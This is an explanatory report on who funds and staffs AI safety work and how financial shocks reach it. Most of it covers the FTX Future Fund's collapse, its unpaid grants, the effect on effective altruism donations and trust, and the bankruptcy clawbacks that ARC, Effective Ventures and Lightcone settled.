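# Financial shocks and the funding and staffing of AI safety work

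## Who pays for AI safety work and how a financial shock reaches it

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems through research, evaluation, policy and training people. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It also includes testing new models for dangerous abilities, drafting rules for AI companies and running fellowships that bring in new researchers. Most of this work earns little or no revenue. Philanthropic funders, AI and technology companies, and governments pay for it. A funding shock is a sudden, unplanned fall in the money available for a body of work. When one happens, some people stop doing that work.

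Technology companies also employ people in jobs that outsiders easily confuse with AI safety. A trust and safety team writes and enforces rules against abuse on an online platform, deciding, for example, whether a post counts as harassment and whether to suspend the account behind it. A responsible-AI team reviews AI products for harm, bias and misuse before and after release, for instance by checking whether an image generator draws every nurse as a woman. Someone doing AI safety work at the same company might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it is being tested. The work overlaps, and a person who attacks a chatbot to find its weak points could be on any of these teams. Their funding differs more clearly. A social network typically pays its moderators out of advertising revenue, while many alignment researchers depend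 on foundation grants, so a bad year for advertising and a donor's bankruptcy put different people out of work.

### The payers

Philanthropic funders pay for independent researchers, training programmes, most of the nonprofits and a good part of the university groups. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a crowdfunding platform, it grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The new name reflects a "growing multidonor orientation", according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, was the second-largest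 source for several years.

Companies fund safety work mostly by paying their own staff. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic run safety teams, and a few start-ups do safety research on venture capital. Nobody publishes what this costs, but a rough estimate for 2023 is about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This is the estimated size of the safety teams at those three companies and at Conjecture, a London start-up, multiplied by typical salaries and doubled to cover taxes, offices and computing. Companies also make some grants to outsiders. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants in December 2023, two months after the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a fund of the same size.

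Governments pay for their own institutes and for academic research. The UK government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Governments, companies and philanthropic funders can also pay into the same fund. The backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders.

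### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, September 2025), the most detailed public headcount, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff each had. For non-technical organisations, McAleese often had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

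McAleese sorted the organisations by topic. Sorting the same lists by employer gives this picture:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 254 | 331 | 585 | 54% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| Companies | 163 | 20 | 183 | 17% |
| Governments | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

More than half of these people work for nonprofits, which depend mainly on grants. Many of the university groups also depend mainly on grants, so philanthropy may support seven in ten of the people on the list. This is an upper bound because some of the nonprofits and most of the universities have other income.

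Several readers pointed out problems with the count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, leaving out academics who do the same work under another label. The researcher also said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the figure for that centre was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on risks from advanced AI.

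The company figures look the least reliable. McAleese listed 25 people at OpenAI, 15 technical and 10 in governance, while press reports in 2026 put its safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. Those reports don't define "safety", so some of the 200 may work in trust and safety or policy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the safety staff of the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment. 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates but has not published them.

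So the total of 1,100 is probably too low, and it is more than a year old. Research fellowships alone were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though many of them will not find a job in the field. The shares by employer are probably more useful than the total, though the companies' share should be larger.

### The philanthropic base up to 2024

The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, were giving it about $40 million a year. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary widely because it often records a multi-year grant entirely in the year it is made, as it did with $11 million for the Berkeley centre in 2021. A few very large gifts came in cryptocurrency. The largest was $665 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, most of which the institute did not spend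 quickly. The FTX Future Fund was also a large funder for some months in 2022, until the exchange behind it went bankrupt. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million and SFF about $30 million.

For 2024 the grants add up to about $111 million:

| Source | AI safety grants in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m |
| National Science Foundation | $10.0m |
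| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9m |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0m |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $3.0m |
| Manifund | $1.5m |
| Others | $1.0m |
| Total | $111.2m |

About $23 million of this came from a government agency and companies, so the philanthropic part was about $88 million. The table leaves out company payrolls and the budgets of government institutes. It may also understate SFF's giving. The $13.2 million figure is the AI share of a $19.86 million total, but SFF's own chart, as Manifund reports it, shows $41 million for that year. Giving has since grown several times over. Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds in 2026.

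Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. The usual way to measure it is to square each funder's share and add the squares. If three funders pay 60%, 20% and 20%, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. One divided by that sum is the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3, compared with the actual three.

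The 2024 table gives a concentration of 0.36 and an effective number of funders of 2.8. The effective number is far below the table's nine rows because Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of the funding. Using the higher figure for SFF, and still assuming that two-thirds of it goes to AI, would raise the effective number to about 3.1.

### Regranting

Both numbers are too generous, because some of the funders in the table were spending one another's money. Regranting means passing a funder's money on through another fund or person who picks the recipients. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023 and recommends the method as fast, low-friction and proactive (Manifund, 2026). One of its examples is the initial funding for a research group called Timaeus, a $143,000 grant that four people chose to make in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, to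 which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million.

A regrantor adds a new judgement about which projects are good, but not a new source of money. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals until it announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers made their own decisions, so an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could still succeed there. But Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023); the fund's own page on its sources put the share nearer 40%. At the 45% figure, an organisation that drew half its budget from Open Philanthropy and half from the fund would have received 72.5% of its money from Open Philanthropy, directly or through the fund.

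The 2024 table changes in the same way. If Open Philanthropy still supplied 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year and a quarter of the money for the National Science Foundation's programme, crediting those sums to Open Philanthropy raises its share from 57% to 61% and lowers the effective number of funders from 2.8 to 2.5. The correction is small because the regranting funds were small compared with Open Philanthropy's direct grants, but it mattered much more for the independent researchers who lived on those funds.

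The newer funds still rely partly on the same donors. SFF ran its main 2026 round for two funders for the first time, and the second was Moskovitz, who is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended. Counting SFF and Coefficient Giving as separate sources therefore counts Moskovitz twice. Moskovitz and Tallinn have also both funded Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform that launched in July 2026.

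### Four routes for a shock

A financial shock reaches AI safety work most abruptly when a funder fails, as FTX did in November 2022. Promised grants do not arrive, and no new ones follow. Grantees may also have to return money they have already received, since the bankrupt estate can bring a clawback, a legal claim to recover what the funder paid out before it failed.

A funder can also lose wealth without becoming insolvent. Donors of this size usually hold their wealth in shares, often in a handful of companies. Someone who gives away 5% of a $10 billion fortune each year gives $500 million. If the shares fall by 60% and the percentage stays the same, the gift falls to $200 million. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an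 estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. These are off-the-cuff numbers from a handful of people. Chen also suspects that, besides the donors who work at AI companies, Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI.

A funder may also have as much money as before but decide to spend it on something else. This can happen even when the stock market is healthy and the foundation is well run. A foundation may conclude that a line of research is not working, or that a grantee is a risk to its reputation. A new government may give its institute a different mission or a smaller budget. Since the money still exists, grantees can argue their case, and a considerate funder may give notice or a final grant.

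Finally, an employer can cut staff, even if it is profitable and no grant has ended. *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a run of such cuts at technology companies in 2026, including Meta's plan to lay off more than 15,000 people, about 20% of its staff, and a 40% cut at Block. The companies cited higher productivity with AI, which the newsletter calls a contested explanation. The newsletter does not break the cuts down by team, so they show only that large layoffs remain possible at companies that employ safety staff, not that any safety staff lost their jobs.

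Correlated exposure is the degree to which separate funders and employers would lose money at the same time from the same cause. A fall in AI share prices could shrink a foundation's assets, cut donations from AI company employees and push the companies to spend less on salaries. The effective number of funders does not capture this, because ten equal funders who all hold the same shares still count as ten. One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter much, because money for AI safety is worth less if AI slows down. That holds only if AI progress stops when prices crash. Chen notes that the crash might instead come from a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, in which case AI development would continue with less money to make it safe.

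### From the funder to the person

Whether a shock to a funder leads to job losses at an organisation depends on the decisions of the remaining funders and the organisation's savings. A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. If a funder rates three projects at 10, 6 and 4 points per dollar and raises its bar from 3 to 5, it drops the third project, even though that project hasn't changed. Bars rise when the same applicants compete for less money. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that under the new bar it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. They had to assume that the fund's numerical ratings meant the same thing throughout.

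Runway is the number of months an organisation can keep operating on its present reserves and income. It equals reserves divided by the gap between monthly spending and monthly income. An organisation with reserves of $600,000, costs of $100,000 a month and income of $50,000 a month has a runway of 12 months. If the income stops, it has six. When two organisations lose the same grant on the same day, the one with the longer runway may have time to find another funder, while the other may have to start laying people off.

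On July 3, 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund held about $993,000 in reserves. It had spent about $1 million a month that spring, so without new donations it could have kept up that pace for about one month. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, roughly enough to pay one researcher for a few months.

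## The FTX collapse and the grants that were lost

FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies for one another and for ordinary money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded it in 2019, also owned the trading firm Alameda Research. He told journalists that he had gone into finance to give the money away, and the press estimated his fortune at more than $22 billion at its height. In late February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to make grants and investments for humanity's long-term future. Its main areas included AI, preventing pandemics, and building up the effective altruism movement.

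When it launched, the FTX Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could distribute as much as $1 billion. It tried several ways of spending that much money quickly. In an open call, it gave people three weeks to apply, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them. Its staff also looked for grants to make. The fund gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regrantors recommended grants, and the staff checked them mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually approving them within 72 hours.

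By June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Route | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $26m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff | 25 | $73m | 1 | $4m |
| Total | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

The fund did not publish the AI figures for staff grants, so they are calculated by subtracting the other two rows from the total. The amounts in the third column don't add up exactly because of rounding.

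AI made up 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for other grants, and regrantors distributed more than half of the AI money. The fund kept spending over the summer, and its grants database suggests that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August.

Four recipients account for roughly 45% of that. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million in 2022, according to Nover's *Hard Numbers*. The nonprofit Ought got $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model. The mathematician Lionel Levine and his group at Cornell University got $1.5 million for alignment theory, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, got $1.25 million. More than 20 smaller grants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, let university students spend a summer on research, mostly in AI safety.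 The fund also offered up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students.

### The bankruptcy and the resignations

In early November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

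The Future Fund's team had resigned on the Thursday, according to Fortune (2022), though other reports date it to the Friday. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the team could no longer process grants and that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. They also had "fundamental questions" about whether the businesses that had financed it were legitimate. Because they no longer worked there, they could offer only an email address and what help they could give in their own time.

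### How much the fund never paid

Sources put the lost grants at either $160 million or $90 million. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that November that the FTX Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. Some of that money was paid, so Longterm Wiki's entry *FTX Future Fund* is wrong to give the same figure for grants that were never paid. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness nonprofit, received the $350,000 it had been expecting in August and had not yet spent it when FTX failed.

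Bloomberg reported a few weeks after the bankruptcy that the unpaid part was about $90 million. The figure comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, so it is not very reliable, but it is the best available.

If the $160 million in commitments includes regrants, the fund paid grantees about $70 million. If the fund counted some $30 million of regrants separately, it committed about $190 million and paid about $100 million. The lower total fits the June figures better. By then the fund had made $132 million of grants, including regrants, and expected to make another $25 million soon, for a total of $157 million. Either way, it failed to pay roughly half of what it had promised.

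The totals are uncertain for other reasons too. The fund updated its website only once a quarter, so grants from the autumn may be missing. The website also listed some grants that the recipients never accepted. Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after looking into the donor. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, turned down $485,000 for work on biological weapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its site. Neither organisation would explain its decision.

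Nobody has published how much of the unpaid $90 million was for AI safety. AI's share of the fund's commitments was 15% in June and perhaps 20% by the end of the summer. If AI's share of the unpaid grants was the same, AI safety lost about $14 million to $18 million in promised money. The real figure could be well outside that range, because large multi-year grants were probably the most likely to have payments outstanding, while a student with a summer stipend may have received all of it by July.

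Building a Stronger Future, a different Bankman-Fried foundation, awarded the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics, to be paid in instalments. ProPublica received the first part in February 2022 and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024. In November 2022 the foundation put both later payments on hold. ProPublica had already started spending the grant, but the later payments depended on the donor still having money a year or two after the first.

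### The $500 million that was an investment

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million had gone to a single company, Anthropic, in exchange for shares, though readers could easily mistake the total for money that AI safety groups had lost. Without Anthropic, the total is about $30 million for some 70 organisations, an average of a little over $400,000, which fits the fund's own figures for AI safety.

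Anthropic was then a young company started by former OpenAI staff. According to *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), Bankman-Fried led its $580 million Series B, a funding round in which investors bought new shares in the company. FTX's $500 million was about 86% of that round. If FTX had only promised the money rather than paid it, its bankruptcy might have crippled Anthropic.

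But FTX had already paid Anthropic $500 million for the shares, and neither company owed the other anything more. When FTX went bankrupt, the shares passed to its bankruptcy estate, and Anthropic kept the cash it needed for salaries and computers. The estate had no need to ask for the money back because it could sell the shares to someone else.

In March 2024 FTX's estate sold Anthropic shares for more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025). That was at least 1.76 times what FTX had paid for its whole stake. The money helped to repay FTX's customers.

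A group with a promised grant was in a much worse position than Anthropic. It had not yet been paid, and it had given FTX nothing that the estate could sell. At best it could seek payment as a creditor, alongside customers who had lost their savings. A grant already paid was safer than a promised one but less safe than Anthropic's cash, because the estate could try to claw it back.

FTX's failure hit the nonprofits much harder than Anthropic, although Anthropic had received far more money. Anthropic's safety researchers kept their funding while people on much smaller grants lost theirs, which matters for measuring the damage to AI safety work.

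### What happened to the recipients

Bloomberg tried to contact all of the roughly 200 grantees listed on the fund's website. Many declined to be interviewed or did not respond, perhaps because talking about FTX money at that point risked legal trouble. Reporters therefore documented few individual cases, and several of those have nothing to do with AI.

*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the clearest case of a lost post, that of Korbinian Kettnaker. He started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant for his fees and living costs. The grant had not arrived by November. When he read about FTX's troubles, he did not at first realise they affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place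 on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February, less than three months after the bankruptcy.

Other academics besides Kettnaker relied on the fund. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and Howcroft calculated that university-linked projects had received more than $13 million. One grantee guessed that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That seems high for direct grants, because by June the fund had made only 119 grants of less than $50,000 to anyone. It is more plausible if it includes students funded through other organisations, such as the Atlas Fellowship, which had $5 million from the fund for scholarships and a summer programme for high-school students.

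Organisations generally had more options than individuals. ProPublica's managers told staff that they would continue the pandemic reporting and pay for it from other resources. Several of the larger AI safety grantees could also turn to other funders. Open Philanthropy has made grants to the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, and SFF has funded Ought. These groups had track records and the other large funders already knew them, though this doesn't prove that anyone replaced the FTX money in full.

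The Future Fund had sought out people who would leave a job on the strength of a first grant. By June 2022, its regrantors had made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. The fund thought it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors found, and other funders would not have known about many of them either. After the collapse, Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, set up an emergency fund for stranded grantees, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for its own funding.

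Some grantees had chosen FTX over other funders. In the discussion under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, someone from Lightcone, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, explained why it had accepted a Future Fund grant despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Taking his money left more of Open Philanthropy's money for others, and it seemed to come with more independence. But Lightcone had borrowed from someone else to buy property, because a loan from FTX would have tied it to FTX for years. That decision probably saved Lightcone a good deal of trouble.

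### Measuring the loss against 2021 and against expectations

The collapse cost AI safety work nothing compared with 2021, because the Future Fund did not exist then and losing it only returned the field to its earlier funders. Open Philanthropy alone gave $80 million towards reducing risks from advanced AI in 2021, according to GISME's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, an article on the website of a Georgetown University institute. The Future Fund's $32 million was a windfall on top of that, and grantees had already received some of it.

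But people had based their plans for 2023 on the new money continuing, rather than on 2021 funding levels. They had hired staff, started degrees and turned down other jobs. The fund does not seem to have published a 2023 budget, so any estimate of what it would have spent has to start from its 2022 plans and grants. The estimates below assume that AI would have received 15% to 20% of the total, as it did in 2022.

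| Way of measuring the loss | AI safety money lost |
|---|---|
| Compared with 2021 | None |
| Promised but never paid | $14m–18m, once |
| Expected for 2023 if the fund gave $100m | $15m–20m |
| Expected for 2023 at the pace of early 2022 | $60m–80m |
| Expected for 2023 if the fund gave $1bn | $150m–200m |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the fund would have kept committing money at the rate of its first four months or so, when it committed $132 million. That comes to about $400 million a year. At that rate, the Future Fund would have given more to AI safety in 2023 than Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave about $76 million that year. Another $60 million to $80 million from FTX would have brought the total to between $136 million and $156 million, so the collapse would have removed 44% to 51% of the expected money.

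However, four months is a short period to project from. New funds often start with a burst of obvious grants, and the fund had no plans to run another open call in the months after June, but its AI giving seems to have picked up over the summer. A single large grant could also raise or lower the projection, since the $6.5 million for the Center for AI Safety was a fifth of the AI total.

The $1 billion figure deserves less weight because the fund said only that it could "in principle" spend that much, and it committed far less. Regrantors also used their money more slowly than the fund had planned for. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for them to use by October, but by June they had used $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants.

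Even the middle estimate overstates the loss in one respect, because some projects would have found money elsewhere. The fund's staff had expected that the best grants they found on their own would "largely get funded anyway". They were more optimistic about regranting, which mostly found projects they had not heard of. Most of the fund's AI grants came from regrantors, so AI safety's share of the lost projects that no one else would have funded may be larger than its 15% share of the money.

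One donor had planned to give to animal welfare instead of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 because the Future Fund and SFF seemed to have long-term causes covered, but reconsidered after FTX collapsed. If many donors thought this way, FTX had increased total funding for these causes by less than the amount of its grants, and other donors could replace some of the lost money.

It is also somewhat odd to count the expected money as a loss, since much of FTX's apparent wealth belonged to its customers. A wiser donor or grantee would have expected less. But people had made plans around the money, and abandoning those plans did real harm. A comparison with 2021 leaves out Kettnaker's place at Cambridge, because he had not yet started then.

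### Lost money and lost trust

Many AI safety researchers and donors belonged to the effective altruism movement or shared its concern about AI. Within days of the bankruptcy, Kahn suggested that if the movement fell into disrepute, talented students might avoid the field and other donors might leave.

Most of the figures on what happened next come from the movement's own organisations, which publish data on such things as donations and website visits. EA Funds, a platform through which people give to the Long-Term Future Fund and three other funds, received 23% less in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022. The drop had been 35% up to the end of August, but some unusually large gifts in September narrowed it. The Long-Term Future Fund received $875,000 that month, compared with about $1.3 million in the previous eight months combined.

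FTX's collapse can explain only part of the drop in donations to EA Funds since 2021. Compared with the first nine months of 2021, donations were already about 44% lower in the same months of 2022, before the bankruptcy, and 57% lower in 2023. A few large gifts in 2021 might explain the earlier drop, as might the fall in technology shares and cryptocurrencies during 2022.

The number of donors is stronger evidence, because one rich person cannot change it much. It grew year over year in every month from the start of EA Funds in 2017 until December 2022, the first full month after the collapse. By September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier. The number of donors rose by 6% from November to December 2022, compared with an average of 36% over the previous five years.

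Pledges fell even more sharply. Giving What We Can asks people to promise at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity, and in 2023 it was getting about 70% fewer new pledges a month than in 2022. The drop in January was 80%, but the organisation had not held its usual pledge drive that winter. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150.

In December 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs many of the movement's events and online services, surveyed people in the movement. Respondents' satisfaction with the movement had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. About 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate with it because of the crisis.

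People disagreed about how bad this was. One of the survey's authors thought morale had fallen relatively little. Some readers replied that a drop of up to a point is large, because people rarely rate anything like this below 7 or above 9.5. The satisfaction score probably matters less than the 38%, because people who keep their distance from a movement may stop giving, applying for jobs or recommending it to friends. But the survey asked about people's intentions a month after the shock, and some may have changed their minds since.

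The loss of trust extended to the movement's leaders. In the comments on the resignation letter, a former Alameda employee said that some of these leaders had been told about Bankman-Fried's conduct after a group of staff left the firm in 2018. The commenter had heard this from others and had not been present. Another commenter thought that such claims exaggerated what the leaders knew. Someone deciding whether to stay needed to know whether the leaders had ignored a warning, and replacing the grants would not settle that.

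Few people outside effective altruism seem to have connected the movement with FTX. Rethink Priorities interviewed university students between November 2022 and February 2023, and most had never come across effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, only 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. In a survey of the American public, about 99% of those who had heard of the movement did not mention FTX.

The published data cannot separate the effect of lost money from that of lost trust, because they include no group that suffered only one of the two. The Future Fund had granted the Centre for Effective Altruism $13.9 million, for example, so the bankruptcy threatened the centre's budget in the same week that it damaged effective altruism's reputation. If the centre's newsletter then lost subscribers, disillusioned readers may have left, or the centre may have had less to spend on finding new ones. Separate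 counts of new subscriptions and cancellations would help to distinguish these explanations, but the public figures give only the net change. The donor figures likewise do not show whether old donors stopped giving or fewer new ones started.

Other events around the same time also make the effect of the collapse hard to isolate. In August 2022 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders and an adviser to the Future Fund, published a popular book, *What We Owe the Future*. The publicity raised interest that autumn, so a later fall may partly be a return to normal. Several unrelated scandals followed early in 2023, after the December survey but before most of the donation data. The economy matters too, because many donors work in technology, and some were losing their jobs or losing money on their shares.

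These figures are also about effective altruism rather than AI safety. The two overlapped heavily in 2022, but ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and drew people into AI safety who had no connection with effective altruism. McAleese's count of people in the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so disillusionment may have slowed the field's growth but did not stop it. The figures from 80,000 Hours, which steers many people towards AI safety jobs, showed no large effect from FTX.

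## Bankruptcy claims on grants already paid

Grantees who had received their FTX money could still lose it. When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property forms an estate, which its managers run for the benefit of the people it owes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the estate can recover some earlier payments. Otherwise a failing company could pay its favourite creditors in full or give its property away, leaving less for everyone else. At FTX, John Ray, who took over as chief executive at the bankruptcy, and his lawyers were responsible for these claims.

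### How an estate recovers a gift

A bankruptcy estate can recover certain payments, called preferences, that the company made in the 90 days before it filed. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its 90-day period began on 13 August. A payment in that period is a preference if it went to a creditor for an earlier debt, was made while the company was insolvent, and gave the creditor more than a liquidation would have. The U.S. Code presumes that the company was insolvent during those 90 days. For payments to insiders, such as directors, the period is a year.

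Suppose FTX owed a supplier $100,000 and paid in full in October 2022. The estate could demand the $100,000 back, and the supplier would have to claim it alongside the other creditors. The supplier could keep the money if the payment was routine, or if it had delivered new goods of the same value in exchange. Payments of this kind, known as preferences, were exempt below $7,575 in a business bankruptcy at the time.

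This rule fits gifts badly. The US Department of Justice notes in its manual for civil lawyers that a preference requires a creditor and therefore a credit transaction, but a donor usually owes the charity nothing. A grantee with a binding promise of instalments might count as a creditor, though, so an instalment paid in September 2022 was less safe from recovery than a gift that had not been promised.

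The greater danger to charities is the law on fraudulent transfers, which covers payments made up to two years before a bankruptcy filing. For FTX, that period began in November 2020, long before the Future Fund existed. The estate can recover a payment even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It can do so if the company made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can also do so, regardless of anyone's intent, if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent because of the payment.

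A gift brings the donor nothing of equal value, so the second ground depends mostly on the donor's finances. A recipient who took the money in good faith can keep it only to the extent that they gave the company value in return. A firm that sold FTX $1 million of computers at a fair price can therefore keep the money. Spending a $1 million grant honestly on alignment research is not in itself a defence, because the research gave FTX nothing that creditors could use, even if it helped many people.

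Since 1998, federal law has protected some charitable gifts from being reclaimed in bankruptcy. A charity can keep a donation of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or more if the donor usually gives on that scale. But the law protects only gifts from individuals, not companies or foundations, and it does not cover gifts made with intent to defraud, so FTX's grantees could hardly rely on it.

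Estates can also use state law, which varies by state, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 15 Fraudulent Transfers*. Some state laws reach back further than two years.

Under the U.S. Code, the estate also normally has only two years from the formal opening of the case to sue, which for FTX meant until November 2024. A letter demanding repayment does not extend the deadline. A grantee whom the estate had not sued by then, and who had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline, was probably safe in the United States. Recipients abroad might have to wait longer. One in New Zealand expected a six-year limit there, though he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to recover a small grant.

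### Settlements and returns

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the simplest case. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that ARC would set aside its $1.25 million grant and return it once it was clear how to do so. ARC had not spent most of the money, and other supporters were happy to replace it. In 2024 ARC returned the grant, less its legal and administrative expenses.

Effective Ventures paid back far more. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. In December 2023 it announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $22.5 million came from the American charity and $4.2 million from the British one.

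The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate agreed to drop its claim to that money. In a discussion started by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, a commenter who had read the court motion thought the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts. The 2018 gifts were safer because they were more than four years old and Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them.

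Effective Ventures paid the settlement with money from FTX or from other donors who had agreed to contribute. Its projects therefore did not have to cut their budgets, but any donor who contributed had less to give elsewhere. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had paid for the settlement. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations over the next year or two, partly because the FTX affair had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together.

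Lightcone was in a much worse position. It had received about $4 million between March and October 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The estate demanded $5 million, which Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* described as money for buying a hotel in Berkeley. Habryka disputed this. The extra $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put down for the hotel, and the company that handled the sale still held it. The sale closed a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the company tried to return the deposit, nobody at FTX was answering.

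By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money. It asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to repay the estate. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of what it had, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer and later sued. Lightcone had left some of the estate's messages unanswered on the advice of several lawyers, which Habryka now thinks was a mistake.

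The case ended in a $1.7 million settlement, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (November 2024). Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation paid it, largely as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's process recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. If SFF recommended $1 million a year, Lightcone would get $500,000 a year for more than two and a half years. Lightcone also spent about 15% of its FTX money, some $600,000, on lawyers. Together, the settlement and legal fees cost more than three times what Lightcone had first offered.

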